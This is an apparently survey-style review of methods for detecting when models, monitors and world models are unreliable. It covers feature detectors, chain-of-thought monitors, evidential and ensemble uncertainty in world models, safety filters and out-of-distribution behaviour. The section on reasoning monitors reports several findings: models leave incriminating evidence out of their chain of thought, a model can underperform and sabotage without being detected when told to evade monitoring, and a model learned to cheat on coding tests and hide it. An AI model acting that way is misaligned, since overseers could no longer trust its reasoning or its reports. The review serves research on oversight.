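Using several detectors gave less protection than their variety suggests. Across tasks and layers, the performance of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a method based on nearby training examples, and at 0.99 with that of one that counts newly active features. Methods based on the effects of attention heads differed more, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no useful signal. But simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve results.

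Detectors did better when they could learn from unlabelled test data as well as trusted examples. On Mistral, the best such method had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best method that used only trusted examples. This could help an operator who collects suspicious episodes over several weeks, but it doesn't help stop a serious failure the first time it occurs.

### Monitors that read written reasoning

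Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch things that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model. It found that a monitor that reads only the answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

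Such a monitor fails silently when the reasoning omits the evidence, because the reasoning then looks the same as it would if the model had done nothing wrong. Training for shorter reasoning, which developers use to save money, may cause such omissions. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models in this way and tested whether a monitor could still tell what had influenced their answers. Their score, from 0 to 1, rewards detecting real influence and penalises false reports of it.

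The effect of shorter reasoning on the monitor depended on what influenced the model's answer. When a model adapted its answer to the user's views, the monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a sentence about what most colleagues believe, the score for one model fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the heaviest compression. Some models stopped mentioning the cue, and others mentioned it only as confirmation of a clinical argument, so their reasoning didn't show that the cue had caused the answer.

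The size of the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the original model, not on its absolute length. An operator could therefore treat a large fall in length as a warning that the monitor may have become less reliable, though this wouldn't cover every case. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token. More internal passes made the written reasoning less useful to a monitor, and changes in its length didn't explain the decline.

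OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a widely used model, was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The trade site The Stack quotes the card as describing shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often in OpenAI's tests, but its less informative chain of thought makes it harder to check whether that remains true in new situations.

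In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to reason more briefly, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable its reasoning was from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model when its reasoning made its output easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length.

Another experiment applied the method to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. After the training, the model cheated in 27% of cases instead of 86%. The monitor's recall for the remaining cheating rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with a false positive rate of 3.9%, so it still missed more than 60%. The training needs no list of misbehaviours, which is an advantage under unmodeled change.

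## Experiments on learned world models

A world model's predictions become its next inputs. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write such a prediction as p(s′, o′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and an action a.

### Predictions fed back in

To predict more than one step ahead, a planning program feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next planned action. A chain of such predictions is called a rollout. After the first step, no camera image or sensor reading corrects the model, so every error carries into the next input. If errors grow by 10% per step, a 1-centimetre error becomes about 1.2 metres after 50 steps.

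The planner makes this worse because it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a true value of 5 points, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner will pick the plan with the largest overestimate, which will have a predicted value of about 8.2 on average. The same thing happens when an agent learns its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, inside the model's rollouts. Over-optimisation of reward models is the same problem, except that the errors are about human preferences instead of physics.

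Some world models predict physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds. Others, such as the widely used Dreamer models, compress camera images into a latent state (a list of numbers whose meaning the model learns for itself) and predict the next latent state. This difference greatly affects whether a world model fails loudly.

### Penalties, cut-offs and short rollouts

The older remedies come mostly from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from recorded data and can't try anything out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from each predicted reward:

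r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the model can't exceed its real return. The theory demands a harsh λ, though. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities would cancel almost the whole reward. Yu and colleagues therefore set λ by hand, and their u is an estimate without any guarantee.

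The original MOPO penalty used the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in the ensemble. It is often misremembered as ensemble disagreement, which is how *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties. Suppose five models predict that a robot will stop after 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0 metres, each with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The models disagree widely, but the original penalty is small because each one predicts little variation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) replaced this penalty with one on epistemic uncertainty and reported success on real robots.

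Even the crude penalty helped. MOPO scored higher than MBPO, the method it modifies, on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the remaining dataset, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0.

MBPO itself limits the damage by starting each rollout from a recorded state and stopping it after a small, fixed number of steps. A third method, MOReL, ends a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues preferred a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states that the data covers well.

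These methods change what the agent learns, much as pessimistic scores do with a reward model, and none of them warns an operator. MOReL's threshold could easily also serve as an alarm, but MOReL and MOPO both need an uncertainty measure that stays high while the rollout is wrong.

### The attractor effect

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that in Dreamer-style models it doesn't. They trained the models on four simulated control tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah run, a hopper hop and a walker run), with both continuous and categorical latent states. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, each with a different random seed. For each model, they trained an ensemble of five extra networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

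The researchers picked starting points from the trained agents' rollouts, using the ten states with the lowest disagreement in each run as familiar ones and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each. To measure the true error, they added a decoder that translates latent states into body positions, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

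When the model received a new image before each prediction, the error stayed low from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones. Without new images, the error grew from both kinds of start. Disagreement, however, stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same low level while the error kept rising.

Berger and colleagues explain this by an attractor effect. The model has learned transitions mostly between familiar latent states, so its predictions drift back towards them even when the real environment does not, and disagreement falls. For example, suppose all familiar states lie near 0, a rollout starts at 8, and disagreement is a tenth of the predicted state's distance from 0. If the real value grows by 10% per step but the model's prediction halves, disagreement also halves at each step.

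| Step | Real state | Predicted state | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 0.25 | 12.6 | 0.03 |

By step 5 the five networks agree almost perfectly, because the data determine well what follows the state 0.25. The ensemble cannot check whether the real environment is anywhere near 0.25. On the warehouse's wet floor, the same effect would lead the model to predict that a sliding robot is standing by the shelf, and every prediction after that would be confident.

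Berger and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the rewards that the same actions earned in the simulator, using 1,000 random starting states per run. Without new images, the models systematically overestimated rewards. A likely reason is that a trained agent usually does well, so the familiar states towards which the predictions drift also have high rewards. A penalty based on disagreement would disappear where this error most inflates the planner's predicted rewards.

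Models that predict physical quantities behaved differently. Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble of these models on a similar cheetah. When the cheetah started from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's predictions became visibly unstable, and both error and uncertainty were high. The predictions were less accurate, but they made the failure much easier to detect.

The contrast comes from a single environment, and the drift appears in two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which Berger and colleagues call observations rather than definitive findings. The measurements of error and disagreement are stronger evidence, although the researchers chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall in disagreement would have happened by chance. But this selection effect can't explain why error grew from familiar starts while disagreement stayed flat.

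Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models learn latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix it. Part of the problem looks fixable, though, because disagreement in the table was high at step 0, and a rule that carried this forward would still mark step 5 as unreliable.

### Evidence, doubt and trust

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Lucid World Model, which carries uncertainty forward in this way. It also replaces disagreement with evidential uncertainty, an estimate of how much evidence supports each prediction. The model works with latent states made of categorical variables, for instance 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

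For every variable, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each possible value. Let S be the total. The doubt is

u = W/(W + S),

where W is a constant, usually 2. With no evidence, doubt is 100%. With 38 units of evidence it is 2/40, or 5%. The prediction gives the share 1 − u to the values in proportion to their evidence and spreads the share u equally over all of them.

In the paper's example, the same action in the same situation has led to a variable's three possible values 6, 2 and 0 times. S is 8, the doubt is 20%, and the predicted probabilities are about 67%, 27% and 7%. A standard Dreamer model also spreads a small share of the probability equally over all values, but that share is always 1%. By the formula for doubt, this is equivalent to assuming 198 earlier observations of every action in every situation, including combinations that never occurred.

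If the model were a lookup table, S could be a count. In a neural network, S is only an output, and ordinary training doesn't determine its value, because training compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes and many different totals give the same probabilities. In the example, totals of 8, 18 and 198 units can all produce the same prediction, with doubts of 20%, 10% and 1% respectively.

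Wen and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that penalises evidence. The term is a small weight times the KL divergence between the network's distribution over possible probabilities and the one it would have with no evidence. Training then removes evidence except where fitting the data requires a confident prediction. For a combination of situation and action that never occurred, nothing in the data offsets the penalty, so doubt should be high.

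The last part of the method converts the doubt at each step into trust and multiplies the trust along the rollout. Trust at each step is one minus the doubt, divided by 0.99 so that the minimum doubt of 1% counts as full trust. If each step has a doubt of 5%, the trust left after ten steps is about 66%. If the first step instead has a doubt of 40% and all later ones have 1%, a measure that treats each step separately shows low doubt from the second step on, but the accumulated trust stays at 61%. The attractor effect makes this persistence necessary, but it helps only if doubt is high at least once.

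During learning, the agent relies less on predicted rewards that follow a doubtful step and more on its general estimate of how valuable a state is. When it compares plans, it multiplies each predicted reward by the trust remaining at that point. This discounting is cautious only when the rewards are positive. At a trust of 20%, a predicted crash with a reward of −10 counts as −2, which makes a dangerous plan look better.

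The model adds the evidence from each new observation to the evidence behind its prediction, so an observation can never increase doubt. The formula lowers doubt as much for an observation that contradicts a confident prediction as for one that confirms it, if both carry the same amount of evidence.

### New rooms, falls and a dead end

Wen and colleagues added the method to four existing world models and compared it with 17 other measures of uncertainty. In one test, an agent learned to navigate a first-person maze while one room was sealed, and the researchers then opened the door. A good measure should be higher inside the newly opened room than in the rest of the maze. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over five seeds, for the new method and four of the other measures.

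| World model | Lucid World Model | Entropy of the prediction | Error in reconstructing the image | Disagreement of five prediction heads | Ordinary evidential head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | – | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Of the 40 rival results, 29 were below 0.5, so most measures rated the new room as more familiar than the maze the agent knew. An AUROC of 0.06 for reconstruction error means that it separated the two places very well, but in the wrong direction. The new room had the same walls as the rest and was probably easier to reconstruct. A builder who knew this could reverse the sign and get 0.94, better than the Lucid World Model's 0.77, but nobody could know it before seeing the room.

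It also means that a single room is weak evidence, because a measure might respond to some other peculiarity of the room. Wen and colleagues partly address this with a second change. They repainted a familiar room without moving any walls, and doubt rose there as well.

Another test started rollouts from real states and replaced the planned actions with random ones. The Lucid World Model's uncertainty estimate rose in every combination of model and task, in one case to 5.6 times its normal level and in another by only 15%. In forty-step rollouts with random actions, both the standard and the lucid version of DreamerV3 drifted far from familiar states, but only the lucid version's uncertainty estimate rose. Berger and colleagues described a different case, in which the agent's own policy chooses the actions and predictions drift back to familiar states. Nobody has yet shown that the new method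 gives a warning in that case.

In the most striking result, doubt crossed the alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated running cheetah began, typically four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions gave no warning. Recall was 100% on this small sample, but it is hard to judge how useful the alarm would be without the number of false alarms.

Wen and colleagues also tested a rule that turns the agent around whenever doubt stays above the threshold for three frames. They repainted the far half of a dead end and ran the same trained agent from the same starting point, once with the rule and once without. With the rule, the agent turned at step 24 and reached its goal at step 190, while without it the agent circled in the dead end until step 262 and arrived at step 362. This is a single pair of runs. Across the two altered maps, the rule took effect 145 times,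 143 of them inside a changed room, which is strong evidence that it rarely triggers in familiar surroundings.

The benefit was much smaller in a larger experiment. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent chose at every step among eight predicted futures. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, weighting the rewards by trust cut deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per run, or about 7%.

### The case against evidential uncertainty

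Evidential methods have serious critics. Wen and colleagues respond to two papers, by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) and by Jürgens and colleagues (2024). They summarise the criticism in three parts. If the training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, the data can't determine the amount of evidence. Some other objectives drive the learner to complete certainty whatever the data. If a penalty determines the amount of evidence, the reported uncertainty reflects the weight the builder gave the penalty rather than the learner's experience.

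Wen and colleagues added the penalty because they accept the first point. Their results for the ordinary evidential head support the critics. It scored between 0.30 and 0.85 on the new room and hardly reacted to random actions. The Lucid World Model did better, which shows that evidential uncertainty can respond to new situations. Its objective also avoids the collapse into certainty, because the data-fitting term uses only the average prediction.

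The objection about the penalty's weight remains open. Wen and colleagues prove that the weight matters less as observations accumulate, but their proof treats every combination of situation and action separately, as a lookup table would, whereas a network shares its parameters among all of them. In one experiment they varied the weight, and the agent's score on the walking task barely changed, staying between 924 and 949. This shows that the choice doesn't harm performance, but not whether the doubt itself or the number of alarms depends on it.

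Their proof also implies that doubt isn't purely epistemic. However much data the model has, doubt can't fall below K times the probability of the least likely value, where K is the number of possible values. For a variable with two values that occur 70% and 30% of the time, doubt stays at 60% or more even after a million observations, when there is nothing left to learn. The effect is milder with 32 values, since most of them may almost never occur. Still, an alarm based on doubt could keep going off in places that are familiar but random.

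The size of the doubt also doesn't match the size of the error. In one training run, the error of one-step predictions fell nearly 25-fold, while doubt fell only from 19.4% to 9.3%. Trust is still somewhat useful for ranking predictions. When the researchers discarded the least trusted fifth of predictions at each depth of the rollout, the average error of the rest fell by 11%, compared with 3.6% when they used entropy. A builder can use trust to decide which predictions to check, but shouldn't read a doubt of 10% as a 10% chance of being wrong.

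### Finding the invented parts

Other researchers leave the world model as it is and look for signs that it has invented something. They call these inventions hallucinations, after the false statements of language models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and distinguished three kinds:

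- The model misreads the scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may reconstruct the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action and predicts much the same future whatever the agent does.
- The rollout departs from the rules of the environment, as when a ball that has just scored in Pong jumps back into play.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. The first turns the predicted latent state into an image, turns the image back into a latent state and measures the difference between the two latent states. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last stages of its computation. The third measures the variation among predictions that start from different random noise. Scenes with a lot of movement raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each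 one by the usual amount of movement.

On 9,000 short clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with how bad the rollout was. That is impressive for signals that take so little compute, but the clips came from tasks in the training set. Hansen and Wang take the agreement of three different signals as evidence that they are real. But all three come from the same model, so they can share its errors. For example, a model that has replaced an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one should still be able to convert the familiar maze to an image and back.

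Some evidence suggests that the image-conversion signal works on new tasks anyway. It averaged about 3.9 on ten tasks absent from training, then fell to 1.0 after the researchers retrained the model on 50 recordings of human play per task. The new tasks were a large and obvious change, since they were different enough that the model couldn't reproduce their images well.

Hansen and Wang also had an agent seek out situations in which the signal was high, then trained the model on recordings of what happened. Planning with the retrained model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276 before retraining. Training on recordings of random actions instead lowered the score to 0.228, while recordings by experts or by people playing raised it to 0.362. An alarm from a world model can thus help to repair the model, if someone can safely collect data in the situations that set off the alarm.

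In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) built a separate detector that also shows which part of the predicted scene is wrong. They took real transitions, added random noise to the next state and trained a network to output a correction towards states that could really follow. When they apply this network to a world model's prediction, a large correction means that the predicted state is implausible given the current one. The size of the correction in each patch of the image locates the error.

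In two simulated navigation tasks, the detector had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. Its average precision for locating errors was 0.71 and 0.87, where guessing would give 0.50. The second task had weaker detection but better localisation. Errors in that task were concentrated in the few patches around the agent, where they are easy to locate but change the overall score only slightly.

The detector can recognise states that no action could have produced, such as an agent inside a wall. It doesn't use the action, so it can't recognise a state that is possible but wrong for the action taken. If the robot brakes but the model predicts the position it would have reached by accelerating, the detector misses the error. A second detector that checked whether the action fitted the predicted change scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes hallucinated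 states lie outside the set of plausible ones. The attractor effect produces hallucinated states inside that set, at least once the rollout has settled among familiar states.

### Treating high uncertainty as a failure

A safety filter sits between a robot and whatever controls it, and replaces actions that would lead to a failure. Earlier filters of this kind used a world model to avoid failures that appeared in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also treats any step whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a failure. Its filter acts before uncertainty gets high, because a warning is little help once a robot has started to slide.

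Each state gets a safety margin, which is negative if the model recognises a failure or if uncertainty is above the threshold. The filter then computes

V(state) = min(margin of this state, best V reachable in the next step).

V is the smallest margin the robot will encounter even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The full formula also discounts the future slightly. If a proposed action leads to a state where V is negative or close to zero, a backup policy takes over. One very uncertain step makes the whole path count as a failure, even if every later step looks familiar. This is a stricter version of multiplying trust, and it suits the attractor effect for the same reason. Seo and colleagues encountered something similar with a simulated car. Their model predicted that the car would drive into a hazard missing from the model's training data and then jump to a safe place.

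Because of such jumps, the filter measures uncertainty about the transition (the state and action together) rather than how unusual the predicted state is. In the car test, where the training data contained no failures, it detected 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a version that assessed only predicted states.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. The builder computes an uncertainty score for each familiar recording in a set kept out of training, then sets the threshold so that few scores exceed it. With 99 recordings and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest score. This guarantees a low rate of false alarms as long as conditions stay the same, but it doesn't guarantee how many dangerous steps the filter recognises. The filter's performance is also sensitive to the threshold. In the car test, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised from 95%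 to 43%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results are for 1,000 starting positions:

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
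| Known failures and high ensemble variance, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the older filter, but it still overrode more than a third of the steps, and one attempt in five failed. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures but was worse overall, because it interfered so often that the arm left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

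The filter assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbance. It can steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations that the robot's own actions would cause, but it is not designed for outside changes, such as water spreading across the warehouse floor while the robot is moving.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where it reduced collapses when they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Most of the evidence on world models, however, comes from simulated bodies, mazes and games, and Hansen and Wang note that nobody knows whether their findings hold for much larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors. Simulators are popular partly because they make errors measurable. Berger and colleagues, for example, could return to the exact starting state and carry out the predicted actions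 to see what would have happened. A warehouse can't be reset like this, so an operator there may find it much harder to discover that a confident rollout was wrong.

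## Experiments on training networks to be cautious far from their data

A network returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. World models drifted back to familiar states by default, though no builder had chosen this behaviour. If builders knew what a network outputs by default on unfamiliar inputs, they could train it so that this output is a warning.

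### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of classifier becomes almost certain if one scales up its input far enough. In a ReLU network, each unit adds up its inputs, passes on the total if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. The proof has three steps:

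1. The on-off patterns of the units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, the network only multiplies the input by fixed weights and adds constants.
2. Multiply an input by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so the input can't leave one and come back. It eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the score of class k is α·m_k + c_k. The lead of the class with the largest m_k grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 100%.

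For two classes with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. A linear probe behaves the same way. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number only shifts the effect to larger α, and rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch it.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor needed ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across four image datasets. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, and the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

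### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found almost the reverse in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would give the lowest average training error if used for every input. For an ordinary classifier with ten equally common classes, that is 10% for each class. For a network trained with squared error to predict a number, it is the average of the training labels.

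To measure the size of a shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The pattern appeared across eight datasets, three training objectives, and both convolutional networks and transformers. Seven of the datasets consist of images, such as photographs, faces and skin lesions. The eighth consists of Amazon reviews, and the researchers limited its shifted data to reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway, so the Amazon result is weak evidence about tools that read text.

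Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how training shapes the later layers, which learn to respond to the few directions in activation space that training inputs use. The activations from an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that every layer adds whatever the input. When the researchers calculated the output from these constants alone, it was close to the best constant guess.

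They also found exceptions. Digit images altered to fool a classifier produced larger activations than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimates age from faces drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the photographs, but not when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier photographs, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

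### How both findings can hold

The scaling that Hein and colleagues studied strengthens the signal already in an image, while blur and most of the other changes that Kang and colleagues tested weaken it. Suppose a network scores a familiar image 6 points higher for one of two classes, which gives that class a probability of 99.8%. Both kinds of change can move the image far from the training data, but multiplying its pixel values by ten might raise the lead to 60 points, while blurring it might cut the lead to 0.5, or a probability of 62%.

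Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that each finding is correct in its own setting. They note that class probabilities are bounded, that normalisation layers limit the size of activations, and that a network's output on distant, high-dimensional inputs tends to depend on little more than its biases. A network without normalisation that predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs has none of these restraints. The bound on class probabilities doesn't settle the matter, since Hein and colleagues' theorem is about probabilities that approach 100%.

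Normalisation blocks the scaling argument. A layer norm subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become about (−1.2, 0, 1.2). Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully trained network keeps its expected output within a fixed limit, however distant the input. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. A network with a layer norm can still be overconfident far from its data, since even a lead capped at 10 points allows 99.995% confidence.

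Hein and colleagues' measurements show both effects. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had an average confidence of 95% on familiar images and between 74% and 80% on four other image collections. It was more cautious on the other collections, but its confidence was still far above 10%, the level of an even guess among ten categories. When the researchers adjusted noise images to raise the classifier's confidence, the average was 100%.

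The adjusted noise is the closer parallel to over-optimisation of a reward model, because training the policy is also a search for inputs with high scores. Builders therefore can't count on the drift to protect a reward model. Even where the drift occurs, it may be silent. If a reward model learned from ratings that average 6 out of 10, its default score for a bizarre response is 6, which looks ordinary. Rocha and colleagues point out that, for networks in general, a plausible constant attracts less suspicion than an extreme prediction.

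### Choosing the default

Kang and colleagues propose using the drift by making the best constant guess a cautious one. Suppose a monitor learns to predict the reward for answering "safe", answering "unsafe" and abstaining. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When an input gives the monitor no usable information, it predicts each option's average reward in training and picks the option with the highest.

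| Share of training data that is safe | Always "safe" | Always "unsafe" | Always abstain | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 | −3.75 | 0 | "Safe" |
| 80% | 0 | −3 | 0 | Tie |
| 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Abstain |

The first row comes from 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. With realistic data, in which most conversations are harmless, the monitor defaults to passing the conversation without comment, but with balanced data and the same rewards, it defaults to calling for help.

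A builder who wants to keep the realistic mix can instead raise the penalty above 19, so that always saying "safe" scores lower than abstaining. But the penalty also applies to familiar inputs. At a penalty of c, a verdict with a probability q of being right has an expected score of q − c(1 − q), so the monitor should give one only if q is above c/(1 + c), which is 80% at a penalty of 4 and about 95% at a penalty of 20. Balancing the data also makes the monitor abstain on more ordinary conversations, because it learns to greatly overestimate how common danger is.

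Kang and colleagues tested reward prediction on four image datasets with these same rewards. For CIFAR-10, choosing any one class regardless of the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is the default. The network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. It earned about as much as a standard classifier on familiar images and more on shifted ones, with the gap widening as the shift grew. Its reward was usually closer to the best achievable than to the standard classifier's.

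The comparison slightly favors the method because the standard classifier could not abstain. A fairer comparison would let the same classifier abstain below 80% confidence. The experiments did include such a rule, but only as an upper bound that used the shifted data to correct the confidence. The datasets also have at least ten classes, none of which dominates, so the default was cautious without any rebalancing. A monitor trained mostly on harmless conversations would have a less cautious default.

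A cautious default also doesn't help if the input doesn't trigger it. The conversation about the playlist is mostly ordinary chat, which should produce activations of ordinary size and so not trigger the guard model's default.

### Networks that preserve distance

Li and colleagues' image classifiers failed to recognize some inputs as new because training hadn't required them to learn the features that set those inputs apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the extreme case, known as feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same internal representation as a familiar one, so no distance measure applied afterwards can tell them apart.

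The best-known remedy is the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), which makes two changes to an existing network (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*).

The first change limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many networks add each layer's result to that layer's input. If the added part changes at most c times as fast as the input, with c below 1, the distance between two inputs after the layer is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance before it. With c = 0.1, twelve layers leave between 28% and 314% of the original distance, so different inputs can't end up at the same point. Practical versions are looser. The toolkit *probly* (2026) uses a limit of 6 for its image classifiers, and there is no guaranteed minimum distance once c is above 1.

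The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples. This layer calculates its uncertainty from the positions of the training data, whereas evidential networks must learn how much evidence they have. The higher the uncertainty, the more the layer shrinks the score. A score of 4 normally means a probability of 98%, but if the layer divides that score by 4, the probability falls to 73%.

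Liu and colleagues tested how well the network's confidence separates familiar from new inputs. The figures are AUROCs. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 other categories, and SVHN contains house numbers. In the last row, a language model sorts requests to a chatbot into 150 services, and the new inputs are requests that none of those services covers.

| Familiar data | New data | Ordinary network | New output layer only | SNGP | Ten ordinary networks |
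|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 |
| Chatbot requests | Requests outside all services | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |

On images, the new output layer accounts for nearly all of the gain. Limiting the stretch adds almost nothing on images and 0.028 on text. SNGP does well when the new inputs are very different from the training data, but it barely improves on an ordinary network when the two are similar sets of photographs. Its probabilities were also better calibrated on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the calibration error fell from 25.8% to 6.0%, compared with 14.6% for the ensemble.

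The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that SNGP can't represent the disagreement between quite different solutions that fit the training data equally well.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more critical of this whole family of methods. They tested whether uncertainty tracks the network's performance as images gradually change, a stricter test than recognising a new dataset, and found that these methods often do poorly. For some of them, strengthening the constraint meant to prevent feature collapse was only weakly related to how well they detected new inputs. They also point out that somebody has to choose which distance to preserve. The usual choice for images compares them pixel by pixel, which may have little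 to do with meaning.

Methods that judge uncertainty by distance from the training data can also raise needless alarms. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a wave-like function and tested them on questions about points far from the data. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of these questions from the training data alone. Distance-based methods rated those questions as the most uncertain, while ensembles of networks gave confident wrong answers to them.

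Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied SNGP to a reward model that compares two responses directly, which avoids the arbitrary offset in separate scores. During training, if the reward model's uncertainty about a comparison is above a threshold, it fails loudly by passing the pair to a stronger language model to judge.

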